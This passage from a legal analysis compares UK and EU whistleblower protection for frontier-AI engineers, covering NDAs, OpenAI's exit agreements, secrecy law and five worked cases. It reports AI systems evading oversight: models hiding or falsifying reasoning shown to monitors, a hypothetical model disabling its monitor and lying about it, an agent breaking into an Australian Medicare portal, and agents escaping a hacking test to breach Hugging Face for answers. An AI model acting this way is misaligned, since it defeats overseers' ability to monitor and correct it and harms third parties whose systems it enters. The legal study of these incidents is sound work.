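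Whistleblowing claims also seem only slightly harder to win than claims on other grounds, at least by the 38% measure. The statistics are based on which boxes claimants ticked on the form, and they leave out people who had a good claim but never brought it.

The interviews and publications suggest several reasons not to pursue a claim. Legal aid is unavailable unless the claim also involves discrimination. Employers usually hold most of the documents, and some deliver large bundles of them late at night or make a serious settlement offer only just before the hearing. Tribunals are slow. One whistleblower accepted a settlement because judgments are searchable online and future employers might find the case. Another won but was financially worse off than if they had never spoken up. But losing claimants do not normally have to pay the employer's costs, and one person who appeared without a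 lawyer reported no direct financial costs.

To reduce some of these burdens, the Directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice and allows them to offer financial and psychological support. They must also provide legal aid in certain criminal and cross-border cases. In other cases, legal aid depends on national law.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives some idea of how common retaliation is. It examines 30 people chosen at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American campaign group, and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of between 13 and 17. The ranges reflect cases in which the sources were inconclusive. At least six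 people lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

These numbers do not give the odds for a typical engineer. The lists contain famous cases, in which somebody eventually listened, and leave out workers whose warnings went unnoticed. This could make the retaliation rate too high or too low, since a dramatic dismissal attracts reporters but publicity can also restrain an employer. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, a count of 17 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 73%. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, and the study did not compare countries with different laws, so it cannot show whether PIDA or the Directive prevents more retaliation.

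It is more useful on what deters people from reporting. At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. Stronger protection against employers addresses only the fear of retaliation.

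## Nondisclosure agreements, trade secrets and state secrets

Most AI engineers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company, and some companies ask them to sign another when they leave. UK and EU law both stop employers from using these agreements to silence whistleblowers, but only for the disclosures that each law protects.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Under section 43J of the 1996 Act, a term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void "in so far as" it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *ABC & Others v Telegraph Media Group Limited* explains that the rule also covers settlement agreements, in which a worker gives up legal claims, usually for money. The rest of the contract remains in force, so an engineer who may tell the HSE about a dangerous model still can't sell her employer's training methods to a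 rival.

The EU equivalent is Article 24 of the Directive, in the chapter *Protection Measures* (2020). Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" may waive or limit the rights the Directive gives. This includes an agreement to use private arbitration that was signed before any dispute.

Suppose both engineers have promised never to discuss their company's models with outsiders. The company follows every rule but releases a model that the engineers reasonably consider dangerous. If the London engineer tells the HSE, and her report meets the British conditions, the company can't use the promise against her. Her colleague has no breach to report, so he has no right under the Directive that Article 24 could preserve. Unless national law goes further, as in Ireland and France, the company can hold him to his promise. If the company had skipped tests that the AI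 Act requires, he could report that despite the promise.

Section 43J is narrower than Article 24 in that it covers only agreements with the employer. A London engineer's share agreement may be with the American parent company. An outside tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement directly with the developer, which counts as her employer only in some circumstances. In both cases the worker may have to rely on the general law of confidence instead.

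A void nondisclosure clause can still deter a worker who doesn't know it is void. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, notes that a nondisclosure agreement can deter people even when a court might refuse to enforce it. PIDA has no penalty for including a void clause. The Directive requires penalties for anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting, which could apply to a company that threatens staff with a blanket ban.

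### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes the reporting, adds that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

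The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the wording. Signatories agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and to avoid "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Breaking these promises would make them liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. The post estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, but several people on early versions of the list replied that they had never signed.

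Daniel Kokotajlo, who later gave evidence to MPs, refused to sign. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, and estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision on cancelling equity and said the company had never used it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release people who had signed it, unless the clause was mutual.

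After the release, one former employee replied to the forum post that they were free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still forbidden to reveal that the agreement had existed, and had to ask the company for permission to do so. Another doubted the legal status of the release email, because the agreement required both sides to sign any change.

Suppose a developer used the same clauses in London and in an EU country that goes no further than the Directive:

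| What the former engineer discloses | UK law | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| To a suitable authority: the filters are weak and the model could help someone build a biological weapon, although the company has broken no rule | Clause void if the disclosure meets the health or safety test | Clause unaffected |
| To a suitable authority: the company skipped the adversarial testing that the AI Act requires | Clause void | Clause has no effect |
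| To a newspaper: the company skipped that testing | Clause void if she meets the conditions for going to the press | Clause has no effect if he meets the conditions for going public |
| On a blog: the company's leaders are reckless | Clause unaffected | Clause unaffected |

The difference between a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause matters most for the blog post, because a non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as secrets, and criticism based on published facts as well as inside knowledge. Neither law protects an opinion as such. If the engineer writes that the leaders are reckless because they cancelled three of the five planned safety tests, she is also disclosing information, which may qualify for protection if she sends it to the right recipient. But someone who only wants to argue in public that a company is moving too fast gets little help from either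 law. A departing researcher may value that freedom most.

Confidentiality agreements may silence more people, though. One signatory who later worked with the evaluation organisation METR thought they discouraged safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because so much criticism depends on what people saw inside the company. Section 43J and Article 24 are much more useful against confidentiality agreements than against non-disparagement clauses.

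Neither law clearly protects someone in Kokotajlo's position. If a London engineer refuses to promise silence and the company cancels her vested shares, she has a whistleblowing claim only if an earlier protected disclosure influenced that decision, because the refusal itself is not a disclosure. The Directive likewise defines retaliation as a response to a report. A departing employee who has not yet reported anything would have to argue that the shares were already hers under the contract or, in the EU, ask the authorities to treat the threat to cancel them as an attempt to hinder reporting.

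### Can the company sue the whistleblower?

PIDA mainly gives the worker a claim against her employer. It does not give her general immunity if somebody else sues her, such as the parent company or a customer whose confidential data appears in her memo.

Under Article 21(2) of the Directive, people who report or go public under its rules incur no liability "of any kind" for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary for revealing a breach. Article 21(7) lets them rely on this defence to have a lawsuit dismissed, including claims for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets.

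The word "necessary" limits what the EU engineer can hand over. To show that his company skipped its adversarial tests, he might need to send the AI Office the test log and the email cancelling the remaining tests. He would be unlikely to need to send the model's weights, and Article 21(4) leaves him open to liability for sending anything the report did not require.

Under Article 21(3) of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower is not liable for how he acquired the evidence unless acquiring it that way was a crime in itself. He can therefore copy a log that he is allowed to open, even if company policy forbids copying, but he can still be prosecuted for hacking into his manager's account. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act (PIDA) has no equivalent provision.

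Koivula and Koch tell AI workers that they may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. Article 21(7) does not contain the public interest condition. That condition resembles one in the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which requires courts to dismiss a trade secrets claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest.

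The Trade Secrets Directive's defence could help an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, because it covers misconduct and wrongdoing, which need not be illegal. A court might find that releasing the model was wrongful enough to defeat a trade secrets claim against him, but the whistleblower Directive would still not protect him if the company dismissed him.

### The British public-interest defence

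Britain implemented the trade secrets directive before Brexit, but did not copy out its exceptions. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on draft regulations concerning trade secrets*, published in February 2018, explained that existing law covered them, including human rights legislation and the judge-made public-interest exception. Under *The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful where it is a breach of confidence. A whistleblower who defeats the confidence claim should therefore defeat the trade secrets claim too.

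A trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Pierce 2019, *The Trade Secrets Directive*). An embarrassing safety test might not meet this definition, since competitors may have little commercial use for it. But Pierce thinks the law of confidence may protect a wider range of information, so the engineer may still not be free to publish the test.

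The defence at first covered crime and fraud. In 1856 a judge said that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", and in *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967) the Court of Appeal extended the defence to other misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest.

*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) is the most helpful case for an engineer who reports a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Lion made a device that police used to measure drivers' alcohol levels. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents suggesting that faults in the device could have led to wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal lifted an order against publication, although nobody had alleged serious misconduct by the company. Lord Justice Griffiths saw no sensible reason to limit the public interest defence to cases of wrongdoing. The court was deciding only whether to stop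 publication before a trial, but its reasoning fits disclosures about a company that lawfully releases a dangerous AI model.

The defence failed in a later High Court case, *Saab v Dangate and others* (2019). The owners of a bank hired former police detectives to investigate after an American regulator raised concerns about money laundering. The detectives came to believe that the bank was involved in serious crime, and gave material from their investigation to regulators and law enforcement agencies despite strict confidentiality terms. The owners sued and won.

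The law firm Mayer Brown's *When is it permissible to breach confidentiality obligations in the public interest?* (2019) sets out the reasons. The detectives had handed over a "document dump" without selecting what the regulators needed. Their conclusions were mostly premature, and the public already knew the substance of the concerns. The judge also gave the duty of confidence extra weight because it was contractual. She thought part of the disclosure might have been justified if the detectives had chosen the documents carefully and taken advice.

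An engineer who sends a regulator two pages of test results is in a much better position than one who sends the contents of a shared drive. She can also argue, as the detectives could not, that section 43J voids the contractual term if her disclosure is protected under PIDA, so her employer can't use that term to strengthen its case. The parent company might still try to rely on a separate agreement.

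The detectives also argued that the Central Bank of Cyprus had compelled them to hand over the material. The judge rejected this because the bank's letter had only requested it. An email from AISI asking for documents would not compel an engineer to supply them either.

An engineer in the EU who discloses a breach of law has the more predictable defence, because he knows the conditions of Article 21 in advance. The British defence also covers dangers that break no law, but an engineer in Britain may not learn how a judge weighs secrecy against the public interest until after she has made the disclosure.

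### Classified information

State secrecy takes precedence over both laws. Under Article 3 of the Directive (EU consolidated text), member states remain responsible for national security, and laws on classified information continue to apply. The immunity in Article 21(2) is subject to Article 3. If the EU engineer's memo quotes a classified assessment of a terrorist group, prosecutors may be able to charge him even if the memo also reveals a breach of the AI Act.

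Article 3 does not exclude workers merely because their employer has a defence contract. They can still report that the company skipped tests on its public model, as long as they leave out classified material. The Directive does not cover reports of breaches of defence procurement rules unless other EU legislation covers them.

In Britain, section 43B(3) removes protection if making the disclosure is an offence, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 creates the most relevant offences. The Act applies to current and former Crown servants, including civil servants, and to government contractors. They commit an offence if, without lawful authority, they make a damaging disclosure of information about security, intelligence, defence or international relations that they obtained through that work. In R v Shayler (2002), the House of Lords held that a former MI5 officer charged under the Act had no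 public-interest defence.

The Act excuses people who had no reason to believe that this kind of disclosure would be damaging. An official who reasonably misjudges the harm may therefore commit no offence, in which case section 43B(3) would not exclude her disclosure. The rules are stricter for members of the intelligence services, who can commit an offence without causing any damage. The 1996 Act also denies whistleblower protection to people employed for the purposes of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, which could include a GCHQ analyst lent to AISI.

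AISI's staff are generally Crown servants or contractors. A finding that a commercial chatbot gives bad medical advice is unlikely to be an official secret, but the Official Secrets Act also covers information whose disclosure is likely to result in a crime. A tester who published a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model could therefore commit an offence, even if nobody had classified the method. Reporting the method to her superiors would normally be part of her official duty.

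An engineer at a private developer becomes a government contractor if she works on a system for the armed forces. That restricts what she can disclose about the military project, but not what she knows only from her work on the company's public models. The law is less clear if the secret belongs to the American government, because section 43B(3) does not specify whether it covers offences under foreign law.

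In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner who could receive officials' concerns. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older espionage laws but added neither. A commissioner would particularly help an AISI tester who believed her superiors were ignoring a danger she could not lawfully disclose outside government.

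### Hazardous technical details

There are good reasons to limit disclosure even when no state secret is involved. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's engineers. Such a law could also protect someone who publishes details that help criminals or hostile states reproduce a dangerous capability.

LawAI thinks a formal government channel could partly answer these concerns, because officials can receive the details without publishing them. American trade secrets law has taken a similar approach since 2016, giving immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the Directive, this immunity does not help if the danger is lawful.

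In Lion Laboratories, the court recognised that it is sometimes better to inform the police or another responsible body than the press. The Directive's necessity test and Britain's reasonableness test for press disclosures discourage people from publishing more than they need to. For example, an engineer can tell a newspaper that testers defeated the filters in 40 of 100 attempts without explaining how they did it.

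Confidential channels solve most of the problem only if the recipient can understand the evidence, store it securely and act on it. The AI Office is better equipped for this than the HSE, which would probably need outside help to judge whether a biological protocol works.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to deny the danger. If the engineer publishes only the failure rate, the company can reply that her tests were unrealistic, and outside experts can't check that without her prompts. She could give the prompts to an authority and tell the public only that it has them. Everyone would still depend on the authority's judgement, but that is a smaller drawback than publishing instructions that nobody can withdraw.

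## Five frontier AI cases under each law

The first of the five cases below is invented, and the other four start from real events. Each case applies the same facts to an engineer in London and to one in an EU country whose law goes no further than the Directive. We assume throughout that the engineers' company sells its best models in the EU, that the EU engineer's country has extended its whistleblower law to the AI Act, and that the company dismisses both engineers soon after they speak up.

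The results are interpretations of the two laws, and a tribunal could reasonably disagree with several of them. An engineer in Ireland or France, where national law goes further than EU law, would often be better protected than the EU engineer in these cases.

### A company releases a model that helps people build weapons

In this hypothetical case, a company releases a model even though, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its refusals), it gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. LawAI uses a similar example to show what California's general whistleblower statute leaves out.

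Suppose the company ran a test with 60 people who had no laboratory training. Half used the model and half used only a search engine. Experts judged that 12 of the 30 people with the model produced a workable plan, compared with 2 of the other 30. The managers accepted these results but reasoned that hardly anyone with a plan could also get the materials and learn the skills. They recorded the remaining risk as acceptable and released the model.

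The London engineer reports the test to the HSE. Her numbers are specific enough to count as information, and she doesn't have to show that her managers were wrong to accept the risk. Her claim is weakest on the word "likely", because the test measured how much the model helps an attacker, not how many people will attempt an attack. If a tribunal requires harm to be more probable than not, she loses. But if exposure to a danger is enough, she should win this point, because the release has already exposed the public and the test is good evidence that the model made an attack easier.

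For her colleague in the EU, the same test is evidence in the company's favour. The company looked for the risk, measured it and gave reasons for accepting it, which is most of what Article 55 of the AI Act requires. He can report to the AI Office, but he may have no breach to report. His best chance is to challenge the managers' reasoning. If they had no evidence that materials and skills were hard to get, he could reasonably suspect that they had not properly assessed the risk.

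LawAI also imagines a model that gives effective guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks, while the company publishes false statements about its test results. This hardly changes the London engineer's position, since a bomb, like a virus, endangers people's safety. The EU engineer has a harder case, because conventional explosives are not among the four risks that the Code of Practice names, and a court might decide that a single bombing is not harm "at scale". The company may therefore have no duty under Article 55 to deal with this danger.

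But if the company made the false statements to consumers, it may have broken consumer protection law, which the Directive covers. The EU engineer could then be protected for reporting that his company lied about the tests, but not for reporting the results.

### Staff think nobody can contain an internal model

The background to this case is real and comes from an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones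 at all.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reads the logs of 20 test runs and finds that the model switched off a monitoring program in three of them, each time writing a false explanation. The company then starts using the model to write its own software. She reports this to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

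British law doesn't distinguish between a model a company sells and one it keeps, so internal use doesn't rule out protection. Her logs also contain facts, whereas "We can't contain this model" would be closer to an allegation.

She has more trouble showing whose health or safety the model endangers. The British list doesn't include loss of control as such, or danger to property or computer security. She needs to explain how a model that switches off its monitor could hurt somebody, for example by breaking into a hospital's systems. Her belief looks reasonable if tests have shown that the model can hack such systems, but her claim is weak if she can only say that it might do something terrible one day.

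The company's public statements may help her. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which would make it awkward for the company to argue that no reasonable engineer could worry about an internal model. The HSE would probably struggle to interpret her logs. AISI would understand them, but a disclosure to AISI would have to meet the same stricter conditions as one to the press.

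The EU engineer's difficulty is that the AI Act may not cover the model. On Pistillo's reading, the Act arguably covers internal use of a model but not earlier testing. The failures Axios reported came from internal tests. If the model was never used beyond those tests, the company has probably broken no rule. If several hundred staff in Paris and Munich now use it every day, the engineer has a good argument that Article 55 applies, and that a company can't claim to have mitigated a risk of losing control while relying on a model it cannot contain.

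Companies can make testing hard to distinguish from ordinary use by testing models on real work. For example, managers might give a model to 50 programmers and call it a trial, even though the programmers' code goes into the company's products.

If the programmers all work in California, the EU engineer could try another of Pistillo's routes, under which the Act applies when people in the EU use an AI system's output. Code that the model writes in California for a product sold in France might qualify. But that route concerns AI systems, while Article 55 places duties on model providers, so he would still need to show that the model itself counts as being on the EU market.

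Other commentators are less optimistic about how much the Act covers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls unreleased models a structural gap in the Act. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered AI agents that had hacked outside companies.

This disagreement among lawyers makes it easier for the engineer to show that he reasonably believed the Act applied.

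Mills's sources went to a journalist rather than an authority. A source working in London would have to meet the UK conditions for disclosures to the press. That source may well have told their employer first, since staff were already arguing about the issue inside the company. A source in the EU would face the greater legal risk, because they would need both a breach and one of the Directive's grounds for going public.

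### A thief could copy the model's weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the memo and called the security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets.

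By his account, he first showed the memo to colleagues and some company leaders, who mostly found it helpful. Some weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent it to board members. He said the company then formally warned him for this, and that human resources staff called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that he was dismissed for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal practice at the company. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it dismissed him rather than just warning him.

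An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The company also disputed his description of its security and said that, before he joined, it had dealt with a 2023 security incident and told the board about it.

Neither law would have protected him, because he worked in San Francisco and the AI Act did not yet exist. We assume that the same things happen now to the two engineers.

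The London engineer could argue that poor security endangers people's health or safety, but that depends on the weights being stolen and then used to hurt people. Her better argument is that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so inadequate security is a breach even if nobody has stolen the weights. British law lets her report a breach of foreign law, and she should mention the Article 55 duty in her memo.

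Sending the memo to the board is also fairly safe in Britain. If the board runs the company that employs her, she has told her employer. If it runs the American parent, she can argue that the parent is mainly responsible for protecting the weights, which would make it a permitted recipient too.

Her claim is weakest on the reason for the dismissal. The company will say it dismissed her for leaking the brainstorming document. It may add, as the bank successfully did in Kong, that it objected to how she expressed her concerns, not the concerns themselves. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than two years, and an engineer dismissed today after the same length of service would have to prove that the memo was the main reason. If a manager told her that she was dismissed rather than warned because of the memo, a note of the conversation made that day could be the most valuable document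 in the case.

She can challenge the earlier warning more easily, because she only needs to show that the memo had more than a trivial influence on it. If the company admits it warned her for sending the memo to the board, it has nearly conceded the point.

The EU engineer can report the same breach of Article 55. The company can argue that its security was adequate, but he needs only a reasonable suspicion that it wasn't.

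His choice of recipient could cause more trouble than hers. The Directive defines an internal report broadly, as any communication of a breach within the organisation. But it protects people who report internally "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the company's official reporting channels. A company could argue that a memo to individual board members bypassed those channels. He can avoid the dispute by also sending the memo through the official channel, or by sending it to the AI Office.

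Once he has shown that his report met the Directive's conditions, the company must justify the dismissal. Sharing a document with outside researchers is not a protected way of reporting, so the company may legitimately punish him for it, but it would have to explain why the sharing deserved dismissal. If three colleagues had shared similar documents and kept their jobs, the company would probably fail to justify dismissing him.

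Evidence is a particular problem in disclosures about security. Koivula and Koch tell workers who need to preserve evidence that photographing a screen with a personal device is generally safer than taking a screenshot, which the employer might detect. A company worried about theft may see the photographs themselves as theft. The Directive's rule on how whistleblowers obtain evidence could protect the EU engineer, but the London engineer has no equivalent.

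Disputes about the motive for a dismissal are likely to recur. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Both laws could cover a warning like hers, and the result would depend on which account a tribunal believed.

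### An AI agent breaks into an Australian government portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using documents released by the Australian government.

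OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation first but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

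These accounts don't mention a whistleblower. Suppose that on 12 August an engineer at a similar company reads the internal record and urges her managers to tell the Australians. The managers decide to wait, and on 20 August she emails Services Australia herself.

British law may help less here than its reputation for breadth suggests. The agent read files on a statistics website, and nobody's health was obviously at risk. The engineer could argue that an agent that broke into one health agency's systems might next break into systems that doctors rely on. This is plausible, but she would need some evidence, such as other runs in which the agent tried to break into such systems.

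She could also argue that somebody had committed a crime, wherever it happened. Huxiu points out that a human who did what the escaped agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access, and perhaps nobody at the company did. Under Babula, she is still protected if she reasonably but wrongly believed that someone had committed an offence. She might also allege that her managers were deliberately concealing the breach, but that ground applies only if the concealed information tends to show one of the other wrongs or dangers on the list.

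Services Australia is not a prescribed person in Britain, so she must meet the same conditions as someone who talks to the press. She has a good case that she meets them, because she told her managers first and then chose the organisation that could fix the website. Until Services Australia knew about the weakness, anyone else who found it could also exploit it.

The EU engineer should not send that email. An Australian agency is not a permitted recipient under the Directive, so he could lose his protection by warning the victim directly, even if his company had broken the AI Act.

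Suppose he goes to the AI Office and says that his company broke Article 55 by failing to report a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of Union law that protects fundamental rights
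- serious harm to property or the environment

The Medicare breach doesn't fit any of these well. The agent read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. On the known facts, it didn't disrupt the site irreversibly or cause serious damage.

The location of the harm probably matters less. The definition doesn't require the death or damage to happen in the EU, although its item on fundamental rights refers to Union law. Under Article 73, the AI Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, reports go to the member state where the incident occurred. Under Article 55, they go to the AI Office, and the article doesn't mention where the incident occurred. The AI Office would also have a practical reason to want a report if an agent shut down a hospital in Sydney, because the same model could do it in Lisbon.

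On balance, serious harm in Australia should trigger the duty to report incidents if the Act covers the model. A company could object that Article 55 is about systemic risk, which the Act defines by its effects on the Union market, and that the article requires providers to assess risks "at Union level". But that phrase is in the duty to assess and mitigate risks, not the duty to report incidents.

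Whether the last condition is met here is uncertain because the access happened during internal training and evaluation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described whether the Act covers models that escape from testing as an open question. Two other incidents show that the reporting duty is unsettled.

The first case took place in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

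The second is the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report on it. The article also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

The engineer could therefore be wrong about the duty and still have reasonable grounds for his belief. If the Medicare breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code would have given a signatory five days to report it, which would be 17 August counting from 12 August. But the duty would have been to tell the AI Office, so a signatory could have met it without telling the Australians.

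American state laws set a similar threshold. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws of California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because three of the laws' four incident categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU engineer might have been in a stronger position if he had given a warning earlier. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who sees the risk of an escape before it happens and tells the government. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications during tests in May but let the training continue. An EU engineer who reported something like that could argue that his company was failing to mitigate a possible systemic risk, without having to show that a serious incident had occurred. He would still have to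 show that the Act covered the model.

The London engineer would gain less by speaking up early, because she would still need to connect a computer intrusion to someone's health or safety. The British list doesn't include dangers to national security. An American bill that Sayidali and colleagues support, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, covers substantial and specific dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety.

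### An employee warns of a race but has no incident to report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over the technology that could end in human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

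The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

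OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued rigorous debate. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer, but thought staff should have the right to give such warnings.

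Suppose an engineer in London publishes her own letter saying that her company is racing towards systems it cannot control. She gives no dates, tests or events, and the company dismisses her.

She would probably lose, because a tribunal would look for facts capable of showing a danger, and her letter states only a conclusion. Because she published the letter, she must also meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to the press.

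She doesn't need an accident to report, though. Suppose she had written this instead:

> From March, the next model will rewrite parts of its own training code. Last month our monitors missed 7 of 20 attacks we planted to test them. The schedule leaves no time to fix the monitors.

These sentences are also about a race, but they contain information. A tribunal can compare the schedule with the test results and ask whether they tend to show a likely danger. She would have a case, though she might lose on "likely" because nobody knows how often a missed attack leads to serious harm. She would be wiser to send the disclosure to her managers or the HSE than to publish it.

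The vague letter doesn't protect the EU engineer either, because moving quickly breaks no rule and the Directive doesn't cover opinions about where an industry is heading. The more specific version may help him too, because it suggests that his company will soon use a model without adequately mitigating the risk of losing control of it. Because the breach hasn't happened yet, he must reasonably suspect that it is very likely. A schedule that managers have approved is better evidence of that than his view of their character.

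The Code of Practice's promise not to retaliate doesn't require a breach, but it probably wouldn't help him either, because an open letter is not a report to an authority.

AI executives have begun to say in public what the signatories said in 2024. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September 2026 that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A worker who raises the same concern about her own company can cite such statements to show her belief is reasonable. In the EU, they may also count against a worker, because the Directive doesn't protect people who only repeat what is fully public.

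Koivula and Koch advise people to concentrate on facts, write a dated timeline and identify the rules they think their company has broken. Two services described by Koivula and Koch may help people who can't do this yet because they have only a general fear. AIWI's Third Opinion lets insiders ask independent experts anonymously whether a worry is justified, without revealing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, stores people's accounts in encrypted form and can contact them if others come forward with similar concerns. This might help if, for example, one engineer knows the schedule and another knows the test results, but neither realises that together they have something to report.

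### The ten results

The distinction between danger and breach clearly leads to different results for the two engineers only in the first case. In the second and fourth, both have arguable but uncertain claims. In the third, both probably have qualifying information. In the fifth, neither has protection for the letter as written.

| Case | Engineer | Probable result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
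| 1. Released model that helps people build weapons | London | Protected, if exposure to a small chance of catastrophe is enough | Danger against breach: she doesn't need a breach |
| | EU | Not protected, unless the company's risk assessment was defective | Danger against breach: the company may have followed the AI Act |
| 2. Internal model that staff think nobody can contain | London | Arguable | Specific information that connects the model with a danger to people |
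| | EU | Arguable if staff in the EU use the model, weak if the company is only testing it | Danger against breach, and geography: the AI Act may not cover the model |
| 3. Poorly protected weights | London | The memo probably qualifies, but the claim could still fail | Proof of why the company dismissed her |
| | EU | Stronger, if he used an official channel | Proof again, but the company must justify the dismissal |
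| 4. Agent that breaks into a foreign system | London | Doubtful | No clear danger to health or safety, and no prescribed recipient in Australia |
| | EU | Weak if he tells the AI Office, and probably unprotected if he tells the Australians | How serious the incident was and who received the report, more than geography |
| 5. General warning about a race | London | Not protected | Lack of specific information |
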